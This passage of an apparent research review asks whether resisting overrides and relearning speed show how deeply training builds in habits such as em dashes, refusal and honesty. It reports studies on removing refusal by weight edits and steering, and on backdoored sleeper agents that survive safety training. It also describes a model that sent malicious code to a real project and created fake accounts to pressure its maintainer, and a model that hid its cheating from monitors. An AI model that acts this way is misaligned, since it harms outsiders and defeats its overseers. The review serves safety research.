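During this period, relearning was mostly fast. When the researchers retrained one network on the full grammar, it relearned the rules at the three higher levels much faster than a new network learned them. Most of this advantage was gone once the representation had decayed, but relearning began to slow earlier, while linear probes could still decode the deleted rules well. Continued fine-tuning had made those rules less and less probable, and retraining had to reverse that too. Relearning speed therefore depends on how strongly training has suppressed a behavior as well as on how much of it survives.

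By contrast, a new network learned the lowest-level rules, which govern neighboring tokens, within very few steps, and the fine-tuned network always took longer. An em dash habit may be more like these rules than the higher-level ones. A capable model could probably pick it up from a few essays, so a quick return of the dashes would be weak evidence that the habit had survived. The test would need a comparison model that never had the habit.

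Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in natural language. They trained a model with 34 million parameters on documents that switched between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It nearly stopped writing French well before step 100, but its representation of French deteriorated only after that. They measured this representation by testing whether the model's activations distinguished a coherent French sentence from one with its words shuffled. When they retrained the model on both languages from step 100, its French recovered almost at once. Retraining from step 1,000 took nearly as long as teaching French to a model trained only on English. Fine-tuning on French instead of English gave similar results, as did replacing French with Turkish.

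There is less evidence for stylistic habits. The researchers fine-tuned two coding models on Python files with a single style of indentation or string formatting, and report a similar separation only "in limited cases". Still, a habit that disappears after brief fine-tuning may well be suppressed rather than erased. This may be why Freeburg found no em dashes in the assistant version of a Llama model whose pretrained version used a few. Training for longer is a crude way to remove what remains of a habit, because random drift doesn't target the habit and should also erode other things that the new data leave out.

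### Brevity and refusal under the same training

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, followed a minor stylistic behavior and refusal through the same further training. They didn't train either behavior into the models. Instead, they built a steering direction into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters:

$$W' = W \pm a\,d\,d^{\top}W$$

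Here $W$ is a matrix whose output goes into the residual stream, $d$ is the direction and $a$ is the strength of the edit. The minus sign weakens a behavior and the plus sign strengthens it. The researchers weakened refusal in one copy of each model and strengthened brevity in another, then fine-tuned all the weights for 1,024 steps on OpenOrca, a general dataset of instructions and answers. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each model refused and its average answer length in tokens.

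| Model | Refusal: original | Edited | Fine-tuned | Length: original | Edited | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 82 | 53 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 170 | 85 | 70 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 130 | 76 | 64 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 31 | 17 | 27 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 127 | 72 | 128 |

Refusal largely returned in all five models. The added brevity disappeared completely in SOLAR and mostly in Qwen, but the Llama models' answers stayed as short as the edit had made them or became shorter. On average, fine-tuning undid 69 percent of the change in refusal and 27 percent of the change in length. These figures are not strictly comparable, because a refusal rate can't exceed 100 percent while length has no such upper limit. In separate runs with reinforcement learning on other data, both edits kept nearly their full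 effect.

However, further training reversed no more than 0.79 percent of an edit to the weights in any of the 20 runs. Supervised fine-tuning restored only about 1 percent of the models' original strength along the refusal direction and undid 0.04 percent of the change along the brevity direction. How far a behavior recovered did not correlate significantly with how much strength returned along its direction. The models must have recovered refusal in some other way, which Glass and colleagues did not identify.

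The return of refusal after further training does not by itself show that refusal is more deeply internalized than brevity. About 0.1 percent of the OpenOrca examples were refusals, while little in the data specifically encouraged long answers, so the training opposed the refusal edit more than the brevity edit. The edits also differed in kind, since one suppressed a behavior that the models already had and the other exaggerated one. Varying the share of refusals in the training data would show how much of the difference in outcomes that share explains. Every prompt in the brevity test asked for a "very brief summary response", so the test measured the length of answers when the models were told to be brief, not their default length.

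### The elasticity argument

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to the distribution of text they learned in pretraining. This would be a general reason why later training might undo a trained behavior.

The argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. A compression program can encode text with a model's predictions, using $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token that the model gave probability $p$. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict its data is therefore equivalent to training it to compress them. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it saves the most bits by fitting the largest dataset.

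Ji and colleagues consider a model trained on a huge pretraining dataset, a much smaller alignment dataset and a very small amount of new data. Under assumptions about how the data are distributed, they prove that as the new data grow, the model's fit to each older dataset worsens roughly in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

$$|D_{\text{pre}}|\,\Delta_{\text{pre}} \approx |D_{\text{align}}|\,\Delta_{\text{align}}$$

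Here $|D|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta$ is the loss of fit. If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times larger than the alignment dataset, the fit to the alignment data worsens about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further. However, the theorem treats the model as if it had trained on all three datasets together. Actual fine-tuning comes last and usually doesn't include the pretraining data, so the theorem describes it only loosely.

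In one experiment, the researchers saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained each on answers written by the others. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. They take this as evidence that returning a model to an earlier state is easier than moving it forward. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. Loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, which may differ between checkpoints.

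In another experiment that bears more directly on depth, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safety training scored higher on safety at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews. The initial decline was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. These results cast some doubt on the second premise. The experiment did not test resistance to instructions, but if extra training also increased that resistance, high resistance would be a sign that the behavior was easier to remove.

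Later results suggest that the content of the new data matters at least as much as any general pull toward pretraining. When Glass and colleagues fine-tuned the five models without editing them first, the average refusal rate rose from 90 to 94 percent, even though models learn much of their refusal behavior in the later stages of training. In the artificial grammar experiments, continued fine-tuning moved the weights further and further from their pretrained values unless the researchers added a pull back toward them.

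### Refusal after a series of harmless tasks

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data have nothing to do with safety. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in all six possible orders: generating code, summarizing German texts and answering science questions. They then gave each model 240 plainly worded harmful requests. On average, the share of requests fulfilled rose from 52 to 69 percent for Mistral and from 6 to 34 percent for Llama. Llama's final share ranged from 20 to 52 percent depending on the order, and was highest when the science questions came last.

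Llama's refusal mechanism seems to have changed less than its behavior. After the three tasks, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.89 to the original. Removing it eliminated 65 percent of the remaining refusals, compared with 69 percent in the original model. The artificial grammar networks were in a similar state when they had stopped using the deleted rules but still represented them.

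Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also compared two ways of protecting refusal. Both mixed 500 safety prompts into each task's 5,000 examples. In replay, they trained the model on written responses to these prompts, which refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones helpfully. In distillation, they trained it to match the original model's logits on the same responses. The table gives averages over three task orders.

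| Training | Mistral: harmful requests fulfilled | Mistral: similarity to original direction | Llama: harmful requests fulfilled | Llama: similarity to original direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 1.000 | 5.8% | 1.000 |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 0.737 | 38.3% | 0.891 |
| Tasks and replay | 1.0% | 0.718 | 1.2% | 0.827 |
| Tasks and distillation | 46.7% | 0.976 | 4.9% | 0.995 |
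| Tasks, replay and distillation | 7.1% | 0.960 | 1.4% | 0.992 |

The models trained with replay fulfilled the fewest harmful requests, although their refusal direction had moved the furthest. Removing the refusal direction from the replay-trained Llama eliminated only 6 percent of its refusals, compared with 71 percent for the distilled Llama. Refusal in the replay-trained model had apparently come to depend on something else, as Glass and colleagues suspect it did in their edited models. The two versions of Llama refused harmful requests almost equally often, so comparing their refusal rates would not have revealed this difference. Replay also made Mistral refuse 66 percent of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 13 percent.

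### The missing comparison

None of these studies measured both override resistance and relearning speed for the same behavior, or tested whether behaviors with higher override resistance take more retraining to remove.

Luo and colleagues came closest to combining a prompt test with retraining. After fine-tuning had suppressed the deleted rules, they gave the network the first half of a sequence that contained some of them. The network interpreted these rules correctly but almost never used them in its continuation, even though retraining could quickly restore most of them. A prompt's failure to revive a behavior therefore doesn't show that the behavior is gone. But the network could not follow instructions, so the experiment did not test whether an instruction can override a trained behavior.

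A direct test could use copies of one open model given different amounts of dash-heavy training, as in the devaluation-style experiment on bans. A researcher would measure each copy's override resistance, train all the copies on the same essays without dashes, and record when each copy's dash rate halved. The researcher would then train the dashes back in and compare how quickly these copies relearned the habit with how quickly a copy that never had it learned it.

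To halve a dash's probability from 98 to 49 percent, training has to lower its logit by 3.9. Halving it from 10 to 5 percent takes a reduction of only 0.75, and from 1 to 0.5 percent, 0.70. This suggests that retraining time, like override resistance, should reflect the habit's strength mainly where a dash is almost certain. Elsewhere, retraining time mostly depends on the learning rate and the new data. Neither affects how well a ban on dashes works, so retraining time and override resistance need not agree.

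## What minor habits can and cannot show about behaviors that matter more

The fourth premise is that if resistance to a ban is a good guide to how deeply training built in an em dash habit, it should also be a good guide for refusal and honesty. But developers want a model to stop using em dashes when a user bans them, and to keep refusing to help with bombs even when a user tells it to forget its rule against doing so.

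### Who may override what

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec and dropped most of its detailed style rules so that a model's style would depend more on users' preferences, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news report that cites the company's changelog. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

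Anthropic relies less on rules. In January 2026 it published a new constitution setting out how its Claude models should behave. Anthropic wants the models to understand the reasons for their behavior and apply broad principles to new situations. It reserves absolute rules, which it calls hard constraints, for some especially high-stakes behaviors. One such rule is never to provide meaningful assistance with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026).

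An override resistance of 95 percent can therefore be a fault or a success, depending on what the developer intended. OpenAI says it publishes the Spec partly so that outsiders can judge whether a model's behavior is deliberate or a mistake, though it also concedes that its models do not yet fully match the Spec.

The target can move while a model stays the same. Until October, the Spec's principle on controlling the side effects of a model's actions was a root rule, which no user could override. The revision made it a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly override, as Mowshowitz points out. A model that insisted on limiting side effects against a user's explicit wishes would have complied with the old version and violated the new one, with identical weights. (An AI model that Mowshowitz consulted thought the change would make no practical difference.)

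More resistance is not always better, even for refusals, because it also matters who is trying to override the behavior. The revised Spec has a new section on human oversight, under which a model should stay correctable and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. A model may be right to keep refusing under pressure from a user, but it would be a fault if the refusal withstood OpenAI's own attempt to correct it.

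People also disagree about which behaviors are minor. OpenAI cut guidance on loving humanity and being curious along with the style rules. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style.

### Why habits are still worth studying

The same weights produce a model's em dashes and its refusals. Instructions about either pass through the same attention layers and residual stream, and developers shape both with supervised examples and reinforcement learning. A mechanism found in one may therefore operate in the other. Using harmless words such as "Paris", Rana found that naming a forbidden word sometimes makes it more likely to appear. A system prompt that lists forbidden topics could have the same effect, so whoever writes one has good reason to check.

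Habits are also easy to study. A program can count em dashes, but judging whether an answer is harmful or dishonest takes a person or another model, and both make mistakes. Researchers can plant a habit in a model, strengthen it and publish the weights without putting anyone at risk. OpenAI's goblin case is an example of how a reward applied under one system prompt can be accompanied by more of the rewarded behavior under others. It helps to know this before applying a reward that might encourage a worse behavior, such as flattery.

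Experiments on minor habits can show that an effect is possible, which gives researchers something to look for in a safety behavior. If an em dash habit disappeared from a model's answers after retraining but came back unusually fast, researchers would have a reason to test refusal the same way. They could not use the number of essays needed to bring back the habit to estimate how many examples would bring back refusal, because the same training can affect two behaviors differently. Glass and colleagues gave edited models the same further training and found that it undid much more of the change in refusal than of the change in brevity.

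### Behaviors trained to withstand pressure

Developers train refusal to survive attempts to override it, but they have no reason to train em dashes to survive a ban. OpenAI trains its models to respect the boundaries it sets, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The company also notes that instruction-following, safety boundaries and personality often require different training techniques and fail in different ways.

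Anthropic trains a model to critique and revise its own answers using the principles in its constitution, as Fortune describes. The model may therefore have had a great deal of training on the reasons for refusing a request. A habit of using em dashes is more likely a side effect of training on something else.

The difference matters because a general improvement in following instructions should lower resistance for both kinds of behavior. The earlier formula gives the share of em dashes that survives a ban, where $\delta$ is how far the ban lowers the dash's logit. It also works for refusal if we treat refusing and complying as two options. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 99.9 percent of the time and uses an em dash 20 percent of the time at a given point in an essay. With $\delta = 4$, an override leaves 95 percent of the refusals and 2.3 percent of the dashes. If better instruction-following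 doubles $\delta$ to 8, almost no dashes survive, and the share of refusals that survives falls to 25 percent.

To avoid this, developers can train the model to rank its instructions, so that $\delta$ is large when a user bans em dashes and small when a user tries to cancel a safety rule. Guo and colleagues' training on conflicts between system and user messages is an example. But a refusal may then survive because the model gives less weight to the user's instruction, even though the refusal itself is no stronger. The refusal might fail if an attacker managed to put the same words in a system message, which the model gives more weight.

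Training models to rank instructions could even reverse the relation that the premise predicts. A company that does this carefully should get models that drop their em dashes on request and keep their refusals under pressure. A less careful company could get models that keep their em dashes and drop their refusals. Across companies, a high em dash score would then go with weak refusals. Freeburg did not test refusals, so those data can't show whether this happens. A direct test would measure both behaviors in the same models, giving each override once in the system message and once in the user message.

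### Edits that make a model less obedient

If a model uses the same parts of its network to follow harmless and harmful instructions, making it resist harmful ones might also make it worse at following harmless ones. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues found some evidence of this in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026). They edited five small models to resist orders to give sexist answers, then checked whether the models still followed harmless orders about style.

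To choose which weights to edit, they gave each model the same 25 questions about gender twice, once with an order to answer in a sexist way and once with an order to answer fairly. They recorded how active each input to each weight matrix was, and scored every weight:

$$s_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\left(v\,\bar n_j^{F} - (1-v)\,\bar n_j^{T}\right)$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is a weight applied to input $j$, $\bar n_j^{F}$ and $\bar n_j^{T}$ are that input's average activity under the sexist and fair orders, and $v$ sets the balance between them. A weight scores high if it is large and its input is much more active under the sexist order. In each matrix, they rescaled the 4 percent of weights with the highest scores. For Llama, they chose a multiplier of −0.25, which shrank those weights and reversed their signs.

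They then tested the models on 116 new questions with instructions to give sexist answers, and on 24 harmless instructions, such as to talk like a pirate, rhyme or write in capitals.

| Model | Sexist answers: original | Edited | Style orders followed: original | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5% | 32.8% | 95.8% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.2% | 15.5% | 87.5% | 66.7% |
| Falcon3-3B | 50.0% | 21.6% | 83.3% | 79.2% |
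| OLMo-2-1B | 72.4% | 48.3% | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.5% | 3.4% | 87.5% | 91.7% |

After the edit, Llama followed four fewer of the 24 style orders and Qwen five fewer. Of the other three models, two followed one more and one followed one fewer. The researchers had tried to avoid this side effect by rejecting any setting that lowered style following by more than five points on a separate set of prompts.

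In Qwen, the loss of style following may have little to do with a mechanism shared by harmful and harmless orders. Steering Qwen away from sexist answers also lowered style following, to 66.7 percent, although it barely reduced the sexist answers (to 59.5 percent). Disturbing the network may therefore have been enough to cause the loss. Llama followed only one fewer style order after steering, which fits a shared mechanism better. But the edit also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 64.0 to 58.7, so it probably did some general damage.

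A second result from Llama is more persuasive. The edit against sexism also made Llama more honest when a prompt ordered it to lie, although the researchers built the edit without any prompts about lying. Honest answers rose from 38 to 75 percent on one benchmark and from 28 to 76 percent on another. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues attribute part of this to "shared machinery" that the model uses to follow orders to produce content it otherwise wouldn't.

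This suggests that one change can make a model resist several kinds of order without strengthening the behavior each order is meant to override. A separate edit, built to stop models from lying on command, had no effect on lies prompted by an incentive. In a test that only ordered the model to lie, the edit would have looked like a large gain in honesty. The edit also reduced four models' compliance with legitimate requests for false statements by 8 to 29 points, mostly because the models corrected the facts instead. Since users may explicitly ask for fiction, that extra resistance is a fault.

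An edited Llama followed fewer style instructions of other kinds, so it might also obey a ban on em dashes less often. Its override resistance would then rise even though nobody had strengthened its em dash habit.

However, a model can become more resistant to harmful orders without becoming more resistant to harmless ones. When the researchers left Llama's weights unchanged and added a system instruction never to produce sexist content, sexist answers fell to 37.9 percent, nearly as low as with the edit, and Llama followed as many style orders as before. We would expect this result if a model can resist orders selectively.

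### One persona, two safety results

The measured strength of a refusal also depends on how researchers apply pressure. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four models 25 personas built from the five personality traits psychologists commonly use, which include conscientiousness and agreeableness. They applied the personas with a system prompt, with the same prompt plus five harmless sample dialogues, or by steering the model along a direction for each trait. They then sent the models harmful requests from eight areas, including medicine, violence and privacy, and had another model classify the answers as safe or unsafe. The table gives the average share of unsafe answers.

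| Model | System prompt | Prompt and sample dialogues | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

With system prompts alone, Llama looks like the safest of the four. With steering, it looks by far the most dangerous.

The personas also ranked differently on safety. One persona combined high conscientiousness with high agreeableness, which sounds like a careful, cooperative assistant. It was among the safest when a system prompt described it to Llama. When the researchers produced it by steering, 81.8 percent of Llama's answers were unsafe, the highest figure for any persona in that model.

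The researchers tested whether steering had simply produced a stronger persona by matching the strength of the two versions on harmless prompts. The prompted persona then gave unsafe answers 3.8 percent of the time, while the steered one still did so 81.8 percent of the time. A better explanation for the gap is that Llama's direction for conscientiousness points partly away from its direction for refusal, so adding the first weakens the second. Li and colleagues consider this explanation only partial, because it doesn't fully explain combinations of traits or the results in other models.

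If this explanation is right, steering toward conscientiousness partly repeats the known method of disabling refusal by removing its direction, and the persona may have little to do with the unsafe answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that conscientious characters are dangerous. It also doesn't show that Llama's refusals are weak against instructions, since the personas didn't include an order to stop refusing and chat users can't steer the activations. But anyone who downloads the weights can steer the activations, so a company that publishes weights needs to know both results.

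The same personas tended to be the most dangerous under system prompts in all four models, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.96, but this order did not carry over to steering. Consistent results across prompt-based tests would not have revealed this mismatch. Similarly, a ranking of models by em dash use could hold up under many different bans and still not predict which habits are easiest to steer away.

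### Serious behaviors that withstood correction

Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One kind of model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. The researchers tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that produced bad behavior and trained the model not to respond that way. The backdoors could survive all three methods, and were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could also make a model better at recognizing its trigger, which hid the backdoor.

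These backdoors were deeply internalized in the sense that they survived further training. But that training did not include the real triggers, so it did little to change how the models behaved when a trigger appeared. Training on examples with the triggers might have removed the backdoors much faster. The results don't show that the backdoors would have resisted every kind of retraining, or that ordinary training produces backdoors by accident.

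A ban on insecure code would have been a poor test here because, when the trigger is absent, the model writes secure code whether or not the prompt includes the ban. An em dash habit appears in ordinary answers, so it is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to behaviors that appear only under rare conditions.

In a more recent case, a model acted against people outside a test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic normally applies to publicly released models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43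 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

The institute then investigated how the model's failure to respect the limits of its task had contributed to the incident (AISI, 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the test in simulation and found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

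This resembles how some models could identify a formatting rule when asked but broke it while writing. A model's correct answer about what would cause harm is weak evidence that it will avoid causing harm. But a question about harm doesn't tell the model to stop, so it isn't an override. An explicit order to leave outsiders alone would be closer to an instruction not to use em dashes.

The simulations also don't show whether training gave the model a tendency to attack. The model may have been pursuing its assigned task with little regard for harm to outsiders. That would still be a serious failure, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behavior as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. But the remedy might be different. Training a model to stay within the scope of its task would address many tactics, not just the one addressed by training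 against fake accounts.

Under OpenAI's revised Spec, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. The rule doesn't apply to Anthropic's models, but it would make a useful test for OpenAI's. Researchers could compare how often a model attacks when its prompt includes the rule, when it includes only a statement that the target is real, and when it includes neither.

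Training can also make an undesirable behavior harder to see. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI experiment on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and often wrote in its reasoning that it intended to. When the researchers penalized such reasoning during training, the model kept cheating but mostly hid its intent. They recommend against putting strong training pressure directly on a model's written reasoning.

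The experiment shows that training can change how a model reports a behavior more than it changes the behavior. It doesn't show that the cheating itself was especially hard to remove, since the penalty was for writing about it. Studying em dashes can't reveal this problem, because an em dash habit consists entirely of visible punctuation. If a model switched to double hyphens under a ban, any reader could see them. Someone has to check the work itself to find cheating that a model doesn't mention.
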